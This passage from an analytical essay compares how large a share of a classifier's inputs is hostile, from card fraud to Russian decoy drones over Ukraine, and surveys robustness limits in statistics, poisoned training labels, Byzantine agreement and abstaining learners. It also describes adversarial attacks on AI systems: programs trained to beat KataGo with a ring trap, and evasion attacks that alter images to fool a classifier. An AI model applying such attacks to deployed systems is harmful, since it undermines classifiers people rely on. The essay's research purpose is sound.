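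Sources conflict even on how many drones Russia launched in October 2026. UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) cites the Ukrainian General Staff for 6,473 launches and describes all of them as strike drones. A monthly review in Ukrainian, Obozrevatel's *Росія розширила список засобів терору для ударів по Україні* (2026), gives 6,076, including decoys. A count without decoys can't be larger than a count with them if both cover the same attacks, so either the General Staff uses the label "strike drones" loosely or the counts cover different areas. Defenders stopped 75% of the drones on the first count and 87% on the second.

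There is some support for the second explanation. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII*, reports the Ukrainian Air Force's suspicion that Russia was sending more long-range drones to the front line, which a count of attacks on cities in the rear would miss. In other months, too, the monitors' totals sometimes nearly match and sometimes differ. For June 2026, Welsch gives 5,744 drones and Obozrevatel 5,749. For July, Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, gives 4,861 and Obozrevatel 4,515. Because the totals are this uncertain, a decoy share is meaningful only if its numerator and denominator come from the same count.

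### What a decoy share measures

Anyone counting decoys has to define them first. Some decoys carry small warheads and some carry cameras, according to Anokhin, and Militarnyi mentions others with transponders that help to locate Ukrainian radars. Although these drones can also do harm, they are still crafted inputs if Russia builds them to pass for Shaheds. Strike drones may also be crafted inputs if Russia has altered them to look like something else, but the monitors don't count such cases. The jam-resistant antennas that Anokhin describes on newer Shaheds don't make a drone a crafted input, because they keep it on course without disguising it.

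Successful deception may also go uncounted. If the defenders mistake a decoy for a Shahed and nobody examines the wreckage, it enters the statistics as a strike drone. As with undetected fraud, the published share understates the true share most where the opponent is most skilful.

The 40% is a share of the enemy's drones, like the 38% in the invented night of air defence. To turn it into a crafted share of all tracks, an analyst must multiply it by the hostile share:

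crafted share = (decoys ÷ enemy drones) × (enemy drones ÷ all tracks).

The monitors supply the first factor but not the second, enemy drones' share of what a classifier judges, because they don't count birds, friendly drones or false echoes. The 40% becomes 33% if that share is 83%, as in the invented example after filtering, and 2% if it is 5%.

Russia sent about 67 decoys a day in December 2025. For decoys to be as rare among radar tracks as fraud is among card payments, at 0.015%, Ukraine's radars would have had to follow some 430,000 separate objects every day. That seems unlikely in a country that closed its sky to civilian flights in 2022, though birds and false echoes can be numerous before filtering. The crafted share at a Ukrainian air-defence classifier is probably well above the fraud share of card payments that go through, and no more than about 40% in an average month unless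 many strike drones are disguised as well. Most of that range overlaps with the spam shares that sellers of filters report.

Bursts of attacks also change the hostile share in air defence. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) report in *A war of drones* that Russia launched 2,500 drones in the week of 11–17 May 2026, or about 360 a day. Welsch counted about 157 a day in July, and Owl Insight's nightly totals for November range from 96 to 707. If radars also followed 1,000 harmless objects every night, enemy drones would make up 9% of all tracks on the quietest of those November nights and 41% on the busiest.

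The crafted share would vary more than that, because decoys make up a larger part of big attacks. If decoys were 20% of the drones on the quiet night and 54% on the busy one, the extremes that Anokhin records, they would be about 2% of all tracks on the quiet night and 22% on the busy one. The 1,000 harmless tracks are invented and the decoy percentages come from a different month, but the example suggests that one country's air defence can move across a large part of the scale within a few weeks, even with the same opponent and equipment.

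### Military systems with few hostile inputs

American Patriot batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq were in nearly the opposite position. Patriot is a radar and missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, largely automatically if needed. The invading forces controlled the sky, and most of what the radars detected was friendly. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reviewed the system's record, and friendly aircraft reportedly outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the invasion, killing three airmen.

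At a round ratio of 4,000 to one, the hostile share would be 0.025%, less than twice the fraud share of European card payments. The detector with a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would then be right in about one alarm out of 41. A crew that trusted it would fire mostly at friendly aircraft. Card-fraud detection has the same problem with false alarms, but the consequences here would be much worse. The batteries' situation is probably harder than the ratio suggests, because the ratio compares numbers of aircraft and missiles. An aircraft that flew past five batteries could give five crews the chance to make the same mistake, so the hostile share per judgement could be lower still.

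Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2025 are both cases of wartime air defence, but the hostile share of inputs may differ between them by a factor of a hundred or more. The difference comes largely from how many friendly aircraft are flying. A military that controls the airspace fills it with its own aircraft, and the classifier must correctly identify each of them as harmless. Wartime systems therefore do not all fall at one end of the scale, and by hostile share alone the Patriot batteries in Iraq would be grouped with bank payment systems.

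Many other military systems take in data that civilians produce for their own reasons, usually without the armed forces in mind. Navies track merchant shipping partly through the position signals that ships broadcast to avoid collisions. Intelligence staffs buy commercial satellite images and read public social media posts, and planners use civilian weather forecasts. The share of hostile inputs in such a feed starts close to its civilian level and rises only as far as the enemy adds to it.

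An average over the whole feed can hide a cluster of hostile inputs in one place, just as a yearly average can hide a burst in time. Imagine a navy that tracks 10,000 ships, of which 20 broadcast false positions. The hostile share is 0.2%. If all 20 are in one strait with 80 honest ships, the share there is 20%, and the strait is very likely where the navy most wants accurate positions. A classifier that did well on the world's shipping could do badly in the strait. The same holds for the bank with the two classifiers and for the shop on the day of the stolen passwords.

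The comparison should also include a defence ministry's ordinary office systems, such as its mail filter, login page and supplier payments. The ministry's attackers may be more patient and better funded than those of a furniture company, but the share of its mail that is spam could well be similar. A single hostile share for "military AI" would depend on how much weight the mail filter gets relative to the radar.

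### Counting in pictures

The share of hostile inputs is hardest to measure in the case people usually have in mind, a drone's camera looking for vehicles. Suppose a drone films a field for ten minutes at 30 frames a second. The software marks a dummy tank and 200 other objects, such as trees, sheds and cars, but misses a real tank under a net. If the dummy stays in view, all 18,000 frames contain something crafted, so the share by frame is 100%. Counted by marked object, the dummy is one in 201, or about 0.5%.

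The real tank is a crafted input too, since someone covered it with the net to mislead the software. But if the net works, the software doesn't mark the tank, so it isn't among the 201 objects. The better an army hides its vehicles, the lower its measured crafted share. Effective dummies raise the share, because a dummy works only if the software marks it. Two armies that put the same effort into deception could have very different shares if one preferred nets and the other dummies.

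A researcher could avoid this problem by finding out afterwards which vehicles had been in the field and counting them all, whether or not the software marked them. This is feasible in an exercise, because the organisers know where everything is. In a war, it would require visiting the field or waiting for the enemy's records. The drone figures from Ukraine are no substitute, because they count aircraft that Ukraine's defenders noticed in the sky, most of which came down where somebody could examine them.

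Smoke and darkness also make the hostile share harder to measure. An enemy who lays smoke across the field affects every frame without adding any object, and it isn't obvious whether the share is then 100% or still 0.5%. Payments have no real equivalent, because a thief can disguise one payment or a thousand but can't make other customers' payments harder to read.

### The figures side by side

The payment and drone figures have different denominators, so comparing the decoys' 40% with the 0.015% payment figure does not show that war is 2,600 times as hostile as banking. The nearest military match for the 0.015% is the Patriot ratio, which is similar in size.

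| Inputs counted | Window | Share | Kind of fraction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments, by number | 2024 | 0.015% | Fraud among payments that went through | EBA and ECB |
| Card payments, by value | 2024 | 0.033% | Same | EBA and ECB |
| Remote card payments, by number | 2024 | 0.068% | Same | EBA and ECB |
| Card payments in person, by number | 2024 | 0.003% | Same | EBA and ECB |
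| All five kinds of payment, by value | 2024 | about 0.002% | Same | EBA and ECB |
| Long-range drones over Ukraine | December 2025 | 40% | Decoys among enemy drones | Anokhin |
| Long-range drones over Ukraine | December 2025 | 38% | Same | Welsch |
| Long-range drones over Ukraine | Night of 5–6 December 2025 | 54% | Same | Anokhin |
| Long-range drones over Ukraine | April 2026 | 34% or less | Same | Institute for Science and International Security |
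| Long-range drones over Ukraine | May 2026 | 30–40% | Same | Militarnyi |
| Long-range drones over Ukraine | 22–28 November 2026 | under 41% | Same | UA.News |
| Aircraft and missiles near Patriot batteries in Iraq | 2003 invasion | under 0.1%, as reported | Enemy missiles among missiles and friendly aircraft | US Defense Science Board |

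## Whether a system fails at some share of hostile inputs

Fraud makes up 0.015% of card payments, while decoys make up 40% of Russian drones. Even a gap this large is only a difference in degree unless systems start to behave differently at some share between the two. The 99% detector showed no such point, but its hit rate never changed. Real defenders estimate, train and retrain on data that includes whatever the opponent has sent, and mathematicians have proved that some of these tasks have a share of hostile data at which the system collapses.

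Each proof concerns one task, and its "share" may be a share of measurements, training examples or computers. A limit of one third therefore cannot be applied to a sky where 40% of the objects are decoys without checking what it is a third of.

### Estimating what is normal

Many defences begin with an estimate of what harmless inputs look like. Suppose a radar station's software filters out birds by estimating their usual speed from past tracks. The speeds follow a normal distribution with an average of 12 metres per second and a standard deviation of 3, so about two-thirds of the birds fly at between 9 and 15. In the statistician Peter Huber's contamination model, a share 1 − e of the data comes from that distribution, and the opponent can set the remaining share e to any values. The defender doesn't know which data the opponent set.

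The mean fails at any share of hostile inputs above zero. If one track in 1,000 has a false speed of 3,012 metres per second, the mean rises from 12 to 15, and a bigger false number would move it further. The median, which has half the data on each side of it, would barely change. An estimator's breakdown point is the share of bad data at which an opponent can push its estimate arbitrarily far. Loh's teaching notes on robust statistics give a breakdown point of 0 for the mean and almost one half for the median. Among estimators for which adding a constant to every measurement adds the same constant to the estimate, none has a higher breakdown point than the median.

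For normal data, one line of algebra gives the median's worst error below that point. The opponent does most damage by putting all the false values on one side, say the high side. Everything below the median m is then genuine, and it has to make up half of all the data, so

(1 − e) Φ(m) = 1/2, which means Φ(m) = 1/(2(1 − e)).

Here m is in standard deviations from the true centre, and Φ(m) is the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below m.

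| Share of bad data, e | 1/(2(1 − e)) | Worst error of the median, in standard deviations | Worst error for the birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015% | 0.500075 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 m/s |
| 10% | 0.556 | 0.14 | 0.42 m/s |
| 40% | 0.833 | 0.97 | 2.9 m/s |
| 49% | 0.980 | 2.06 | 6.2 m/s |
| 50% | 1 | no limit | no limit |

As the hostile share rises from 0.015% to 40%, the median's worst error grows about 5,000-fold, but there is no sudden failure. A bird filter that is 3 metres per second out is poor but probably still of some use. The worst error rises much faster as the share nears one half. It passes three standard deviations at 49.93% and has no limit at 50%, because the normal distribution function Φ approaches 1 without reaching it. According to *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024), the square of the median's error grows in line with log(1/(1 − 2e)),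 where e is the hostile share, and no method can achieve a better rate.

At a share of 40%, any false speed above 15 metres per second can do this damage, and some birds fly that fast. A rule that throws out impossible speeds therefore does nothing for the median at that share, although it limits the error in the mean. If the station discards everything above 60 metres per second, bad tracks can raise the mean by at most 48e, which is 4.8 at a share of 10% and 19 at 40%. These errors are far larger than the median's, but the error in the mean is limited at any share, so the mean of bounded data has no point of collapse. Past one half the order reverses, because the opponent can then drag the median to 60 while genuine tracks keep the mean below that.

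The limit also changes when the software estimates several things at once, such as speed, height and size. One version of the median for that case, named after John Tukey, is the deepest point in the data. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data that any line through it (or plane, with three measurements) leaves on one side. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) gives the worst error of Tukey's median for normal data as the value m with Φ(m) = (1 + e)/(2(1 − e)), where e is the share of hostile inputs. At a share of 10%, the worst error is 0.28 standard deviations, twice that of the ordinary median. At 33% it is 2.4, and at one third it can be arbitrarily large.

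That result holds only if the data are spread symmetrically around a centre. *When does the Tukey median work?* (2020) reports that without symmetry the breakdown point falls to 1/(d + 1) for d measurements, which is 10% for nine measurements and 1% for 99. The same paper shows that the limit can be lower for an opponent who alters genuine data than for one who can only add false data. Armies do both, since a decoy adds a false object and a net over a tank removes a true one. *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (2015) covers a different task, fitting a formula with many unknown quantities. It finds that Huber's method, a compromise between the mean and the median, collapses at 19.24% when there are only two observations for each unknown.

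A defender can bring the limit back to one half, however many measurements there are, by taking the ordinary median of each measurement separately. However, the errors in the medians add up. With 100 measurements, a 10% share of bad data can shift each median by 0.14 standard deviations, which puts the combined estimate 1.4 standard deviations from the truth. The defender therefore has to choose between a method with a smaller error and one that tolerates a larger share of bad data before it fails.

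The error that bad data can cause also depends on how the genuine data are distributed. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) compares the error that must remain in the best estimate of a mean even when the defender has unlimited data. For a share a of bad data, the error is of order a if the genuine data are normal, but of order √a if the defender knows only that their variance is finite. With a at 0.015%, √a is about 80 times a. Payment amounts include a few enormous values, so they are unlikely to be as close to normal as birds' speeds. A bank with very little fraud can therefore still have a harder estimation problem than its fraud share suggests.

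### When most of the data are bad

One half seems a natural limit on the share of false data a system can withstand. An opponent who supplies half the data can make it an exact copy of the genuine data, shifted some distance away, and no calculation on the data alone can then show which cluster is real. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, accept this but suspect that such symmetries may be the only real obstacle. If they are, a program could return a short list of answers with a guarantee that at least one is close to the truth, an approach called list-decodable learning.

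The list has to lengthen as the genuine share shrinks. If a tenth of the data is genuine, the opponent can build nine false clusters of the same size, and any of the ten might be real. False data scattered in other ways do less harm, because those near the genuine data bias the answer only slightly and a program can separate those far away. Charikar and colleagues prove that this works for estimating a mean. When more than half the data are genuine, the error is at most of the order of σ, a bound on how widely the genuine data spread. When the genuine share a is one half or less, the error is about σ/√a, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a tenth genuine, that is roughly three times σ.

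A list of ten answers is of little use to someone who has to act on one. Charikar and colleagues therefore also consider a defender who has a small set of examples known to be genuine. The number of examples needed to pick the right answer grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so a handful should be enough for ten candidates. The proofs allow the bad data to take any form, but they require the genuine data to be independent draws from one distribution with limited spread, and the checked examples to come from that same distribution.

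With checked examples, a system no longer breaks down when the genuine share of its data reaches one half, and its error grows steadily as that share falls. Banks get such examples whenever a cardholder confirms a payment. Air defenders get them from wreckage, mostly of drones that came down where somebody could reach them, and those drones may not be typical of the rest. If they aren't, the checked sample fails the last condition and the guarantee no longer holds.

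### Training on false labels

So far the opponent has corrupted measurements. In a classifier's training data, an opponent may also attach the wrong answers. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied an extreme version of this. With some probability r, each example that reaches the program is one that the opponent has made up, both the input and its label, and otherwise it is genuine and correctly labelled. The opponent has unlimited computing power and knows everything the program has done. For practically any set of rules worth learning, a program can achieve an error rate below a target t only if

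r < t/(1 + t).

An example shows why. Suppose that 10% of genuine inputs are late-night purchases of gift cards, and that two rules fit all other inputs equally well but disagree about these purchases. Of 1,100 training examples, 1,000 are genuine, including 100 gift-card purchases with their true label. The opponent supplies the other 100, which are gift-card purchases with the opposite label. Both labels are now equally common for these purchases, so the program has to guess, and a wrong guess gives it an error rate of 10%. The opponent needed 100 of the 1,100 examples, or 9.1%, which is 0.1/1.1. More data would not help, because the two labels would stay equally common. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* confirms that the limit holds whatever the sample size.

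Rearranged, the formula gives the lowest error rate a program can guarantee as r/(1 − r), where r is the share of bad examples. That rate is 0.015% when 0.015% of examples are bad, 11% when 10% are, and 50% when a third are. With two possible labels, random guessing also has a 50% error rate. On this task, then, the guarantee weakens gradually until it is no better than guessing when a third of the examples are bad.

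A comparison with accidental errors suggests that having an opponent matters more here than the size of the share. If each label has the same independent chance of being wrong, and that chance is below one half, many efficient algorithms can still learn to any accuracy, given enough examples. When an adversary chooses the errors, *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains, the error generally can't be reduced below roughly the noise rate. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a program can in principle be right almost always, but if an all-knowing opponent controls 10% of the examples, the program can't be sure of getting its error below 11%. This is something like a difference in kind, but like Kott's "intentionally hostile" world, it doesn't separate war from peace.

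These numbers don't apply directly to the measured shares, for two reasons. The bound is for the worst case, in which the attacker has unlimited computing power and a full record of the defender's calculations, and no card thief or enemy air force has either. The bound also ignores how long the defender's calculation takes, which can make it too optimistic for the defender. Charikar and colleagues cite proofs that finding a good straight boundary between two categories can be computationally intractable with any share of bad data, however small.

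More importantly, r is a share of training examples, not of live inputs. A decoy that fools a radar during a raid does not become a false training example if someone inspects the wreckage and records it as a decoy. If inspectors wrongly recorded one decoy in 20 as a Shahed, and 40% of the drones were decoys, 2% of the examples would have false labels, and the floor would be about 2%. To add false labels to a bank's training data, a thief would have to corrupt the process by which cardholders report fraud, for instance by disputing honest payments.

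### Agreement among computers

A missile defence system shouldn't depend on a single computer. Its designers can install several that vote, but all the working computers must vote on the same information, and a faulty or captured one may send different information to different neighbours. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease compare this to a siege in which a commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants, and some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

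Three generals can't manage this if one is a traitor. Suppose lieutenant A receives the order to attack, and lieutenant B tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. Either B or the commander is lying, and A can't tell which. Since the commander may be loyal, A has to attack. By the same reasoning, B has to retreat if he did receive an order to retreat. So if the commander is the traitor and sends both orders, the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. Lamport and colleagues extend the argument to larger armies by letting each of the three generals stand for a third of the army, and conclude that no method works unless more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. The limit is the same even if the generals need only approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of each other.

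Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, can agree on an order even if one of them is a traitor. Each lieutenant passes the order he received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant has two correct versions and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants have the same three versions and reach the same decision.

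Signatures remove the limit. If every general signs his messages, and nobody can forge or alter a loyal general's signature, the lieutenants can catch a treacherous commander who sends two different orders by comparing them. Lamport and colleagues give a procedure that works with any number of traitors, though the problem is trivial when there are fewer than two loyal generals.

The proofs assume that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that a missing message can be detected. An enemy might attack these conditions. Jamming breaks the first, and in the unsigned procedure a failed line between two machines counts toward the limit on failures just as a failed machine does. With signatures, the loyal machines still need an unbroken chain of links to one another.

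The one-third limit applies to the share of machines under enemy control, not to the 40% of drones that are decoys. Agreement among the machines also doesn't make their information true. Lamport and colleagues point out that their solution only ensures that all processors use the same input, even if the device that supplied it was faulty. If a decoy fools a radar, every computer connected to it can agree on the mistake, even when all the signatures are valid.

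### Learning one input at a time

Most deployed classifiers receive their inputs in sequence. The classifier answers each one and learns the right answer afterwards, and an opponent can watch this happen. In the simplest case, every input is a number between 0 and 1, and those at or above some hidden cut-off are hostile. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to show how much two kinds of opponent can differ.

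If the inputs are random, the task is easy. The program tracks the largest number known to be harmless and the smallest known to be hostile, and it can make mistakes only on inputs between them. This gap shrinks as examples accumulate, so the number of mistakes in T inputs grows only as the logarithm of T, which is about 14 for a million inputs.

An adaptive opponent always picks a number inside the gap. It might start with 0.5. If the program answers "harmless", the opponent reveals that the right answer was "hostile", so the cut-off is at or below 0.5, and then shows 0.25. However long this goes on, some cut-off still fits all the answers, so the opponent can make the program wrong every time. Even an opponent who had to fix the cut-off beforehand could make the program wrong about half the time by choosing it at random.

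In learning theory, the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, determines how hard it is to learn from random inputs. It is the size of the largest set of inputs to which the available rules can give every possible combination of labels. For cut-offs it is 1, because no cut-off can label a smaller number hostile and a larger one harmless. The Littlestone dimension, named after Nick Littlestone, applies when an adaptive opponent chooses the inputs. It is the largest number of mistakes the opponent can force on the best possible program, and for cut-offs it is infinite.

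An opponent can force endless mistakes only if the inputs have unlimited precision. If the inputs are payments in whole cents up to $10,000, there are a million possible amounts and about a million possible cut-offs. A program that always gives the answer implied by most of the remaining cut-offs at least halves their number with each mistake, so no opponent can force more than 19 mistakes. Rounding the inputs therefore makes the task easy, as long as the true rule is a fixed cut-off.

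The system in the example also does not collapse at some share of hostile inputs. Suppose the opponent supplies one input in ten and the rest are random. The opponent can force a mistake on each of its own inputs, but because the revealed answers are true, those inputs can only narrow the gap for the random ones. The error rate is at most about 10%, and it rises in proportion to the opponent's share.

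Researchers have looked for a realistic middle ground between random inputs and an all-powerful opponent. A smoothed opponent chooses a probability distribution for each input instead of the input itself, and it may not make any group of inputs more than 1/s times as likely as a fixed reference distribution does. At s = 1 the opponent has no influence, and as s approaches 0 it regains full control. If inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the reference distribution is uniform, an input lands in a gap of width w with probability at most w/s, so the opponent can rarely hit a gap much narrower than s. Sensor noise could have a similar effect in practice, because an enemy that chooses a decoy's shape probably can't choose the exact number that a radar will record.

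A corruption budget instead caps the opponent's total interference. The standard setting is the bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of the one it chose. Suppose a bank is choosing between two fraud filters whose true average scores are 0.6 and 0.5 per case. An opponent with a budget of 50 can lower the better filter's score by 0.1 in each of 500 cases, which makes the two look identical over those cases. A program that can't tell them apart picks the worse one about half the time and loses 0.1 on each of those choices, or about 25 in total.

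In general, the unavoidable extra loss grows in proportion to the budget, and good algorithms lose little more than this minimum. A total loss of 25 is trivial over a million choices but serious over a thousand. If the budget is a constant share of all the results, the loss per choice is also roughly constant, and it again changes smoothly with that share.

### Programs that may decline to answer

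Goel and colleagues changed one rule of the sequential game. Genuine inputs arrive at random, an opponent may inject any number of its own, and the program may abstain. They count wrong answers on any input and abstentions on genuine inputs, but not abstentions on injected inputs.

When the task is to learn a cut-off on a line, the program abstains in the gap between the nearest inputs seen so far on either side of the cut-off. It answers everywhere else, so it never gives a wrong answer. Genuine inputs seldom fall in the gap. Among the first n genuine inputs, only the two nearest the cut-off, one on each side, could have fallen in the gap if they had arrived last. Genuine inputs arrive in random order, so the chance that the latest is one of those two is at most 2/n. Over T inputs, this adds up to about 2 log T wrongful abstentions, or fewer than 30 in a million inputs, whether the opponent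 injects ten inputs or 900,000.

Answering only when certain doesn't work for more complicated rules. If hostile values lie in two separate bands, and genuine inputs almost never fall in one of them, the program may abstain on nearly everything, because the unseen band could be anywhere. The general method of Goel and colleagues therefore risks a mistake when the correction would greatly reduce its uncertainty. It measures uncertainty as the probability that k fresh genuine inputs could still receive every combination of labels under the rules not yet ruled out. For each new input, it calculates how much of that uncertainty would remain under each possible answer. If at least 60% would remain under both, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer that leaves more uncertainty, so that if it is wrong, the true answer removes at least 40%. Once the uncertainty is low enough, the program moves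 to a smaller k.

For a class of rules with VC dimension d, this method makes at most d² log T wrong answers and 6d wrongful abstentions on average, however many inputs the opponent injects. With d = 10 and T = one million inputs, the limits are about 1,400 wrong answers and 60 wrongful abstentions. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improves the method by combining all values of k in one score, which lowers the limits to about 480 and 2.

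The guarantee has conditions, and most of them are demanding:

- The answers revealed afterwards are always true and follow one fixed rule from a known class. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) extends the model to answers with random errors, but there too the opponent can't choose the errors.
- Genuine inputs are independent draws from one distribution that doesn't change.
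- The program knows that distribution.
- The opponent decides whether to inject before seeing the genuine input that would have arrived.
- Abstaining on an injected input costs nothing.

The guarantee is much weaker if the program lacks knowledge of genuine inputs. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that the number of errors must then grow at least as fast as √T, even for some classes with a VC dimension of 1. In their construction, a stream of a million inputs would have about 1,000 blocks of 1,000 inputs. Only one block is genuine, and the program can't tell which. Each block has its own rare exception to the general rule that inputs are harmless. A program that always answers runs into several hundred exceptions, and one that always abstains makes 1,000 wrongful abstentions, one for each input in the genuine block.

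Blanchard and colleagues settled how a program can trade one kind of error for the other when the opponent fixes its injections in advance. For any α from 0 up to 1, the program can keep wrong answers to the order of T^α if it allows wrongful abstentions on the order of dT^(1 − α), and no method can do better in general. For α between 0 and 1, both kinds of error become a vanishing fraction of T, even in the blocks example, where the opponent supplies 99.9% of the inputs. But the program makes many times more errors when it doesn't know what normal inputs look like.

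An opponent who reacts to the program's answers is harder still to guard against. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gives guarantees against such an opponent only for classes with extra structure, such as straight boundaries, and leaves the general case open. Blanchard and colleagues improved those guarantees, but for straight boundaries in p dimensions they still contain a term of the order of p⁵ log⁵ T, where T is the number of inputs. With two dimensions and a million inputs, that term is about 16 million if the hidden constant is 1, which is more errors than there are inputs. The result describes how errors grow over very long streams and gives no useful limit at that length.

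The condition that matters most for war is that abstaining on an injected input carries no penalty. Yu and Blanchard suggest that an abstention could trigger a cautious default in content moderation, or a human review in medical diagnosis and driving. An air-defence crew has only a few minutes, and firing at every doubtful track wastes missiles, while holding fire lets armed drones through. If every abstention carries a penalty, whoever sent the input, the loss again rises with the number of injections, because an opponent can force more abstentions by sending more doubtful inputs.

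### Where the measured settings fall

Suppose air-defence software tried to learn what a Shahed looks like from unlabelled tracks of enemy drones, with decoys as the bad data. At the usual 40% decoys, the ordinary median of one measurement would be off by up to one standard deviation, while Tukey's median of several measurements would have failed. On the night of 5–6 December 2025, when about 54% of the drones were decoys, both would have failed. A modest set of tracks matched to inspected wreckage could make either failure avoidable, if the sample were representative. The enemy's conduct is the same in each case, and whether it exceeds the software's limit depends on the software's design and the wreckage.

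The share of hostile inputs also exceeds these limits in civilian systems. In the invented attack on an online shop, 97.6% of the day's login attempts were hostile, so about one in 41 came from a genuine customer. A program that had to learn what customers look like from that day's unlabelled attempts alone might have to pick the true pattern out from up to 40 false ones of the same size. But the shop has years of records of customers it knows to be genuine, and when it doubts a visitor it can ask for a code sent by phone, which lets it put off the decision with almost no loss. It can therefore withstand a larger hostile share than any the drone monitors report.

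The thresholds are therefore real, but a high share of hostile inputs doesn't by itself put a system past them. Where they lie depends on whether the defender has verified examples to work from, knows what ordinary inputs look like, can authenticate its own machines and can tolerate leaving a case undecided. War could still differ in kind if fighting regularly deprived defenders of these advantages in a way that no civilian attack does, but counting hostile inputs can't show whether this happens.

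## Why equal shares can hide unequal opponents

The share of inputs that are hostile counts each hostile input equally, whoever sent it. Two classifiers with equal shares may therefore face opponents of very different skill, and a classifier that is rarely attacked may face the most skilful opponent.

### Half the moves in Go

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and try to surround territory. The hostile share of moves is therefore 50% whether the opponent is a beginner, a champion or a machine. A champion is much harder to beat than a beginner, so the share alone doesn't determine how hard a setting is.

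KataGo is a free program that plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat it. Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, but these attackers learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could use the copy's neural network to evaluate any position, but had no access to the numbers inside it.

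The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It won 99.9% of games against a version that didn't look ahead, and its training took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. After KataGo got a simple rule against passing too soon, this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the protected version. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions, which takes over an hour per move on good home equipment, the second attacker still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically rated its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

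The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the attacker. Opponents therefore can't always be ranked on a single scale of strength, so adding a "strength" score to the hostile share would not fully fix that measure. The attacker's method also works when a human uses it. A Go expert on the team studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time on a public server.

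KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. The old attacker then won none of 50 games against a version that examined only 32 positions per move. After further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same network examining 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was an extended version of the developers' own method. The original attacker never won against it, but retraining with 8% as much computing as the defence used brought its win rate back up to 92%. Another attacker found a new way to make KataGo give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against a version examining 512 positions. In the second defence, attacker and defender took turns training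 against each other for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with one that can compare distant parts directly.

| Defence | Positions examined per move | Wins by an attacker trained to beat it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| None | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
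| Practice on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| Same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Same, against a different attacker | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

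The defences helped. The attacker that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions instead of 512. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any attack that stays the same took few resources. But no defence withstood an attacker that could train against it afterwards, and the opponent's share of the moves stayed the same throughout.

Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their attackers also had unlimited practice games against a copy that never changed, which few real opponents have. Spammers come fairly close, because they can open an account with a mail provider and send it test messages all day. An army would usually have to capture or steal the enemy's classifier before it could practice, so a civilian attacker may be better placed in this respect than a military one.

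### What the attacker knows

In a 2022 RAND study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much knowing the target model helps an attacker. They trained a simple classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and it labelled 73% of new pictures correctly. They then ran an evasion attack that changes every pixel slightly. An attacker without the real model has to calculate the changes on a substitute they have built and hope that the altered pictures also fool the original.

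| What the attacker had | Pictures labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Neither the training data nor the model's design | 18% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Both, but not the trained model itself | 10% |
| Everything | 8% |

The attacker altered every picture behind the last five figures, so the crafted share was 100% in each case, yet accuracy ranged from 18% to 8%. That difference is real but small compared with the drop from 73%. An attacker who knew nothing about the model caused 55 of the 65 percentage points of lost accuracy. Random guessing among ten categories would be right 10% of the time, so at 18% the classifier was already almost useless. In this test, whether someone had calculated the changes mattered much more than how much the attacker knew about the model.

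Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary from case to case. They chose a simple model and data set to show that knowledge can matter, and they altered the image files directly. An enemy who can only change the scene in front of a camera has a harder job, as the team found when it flew a drone over printed patterns.

### When a fixed number is enough

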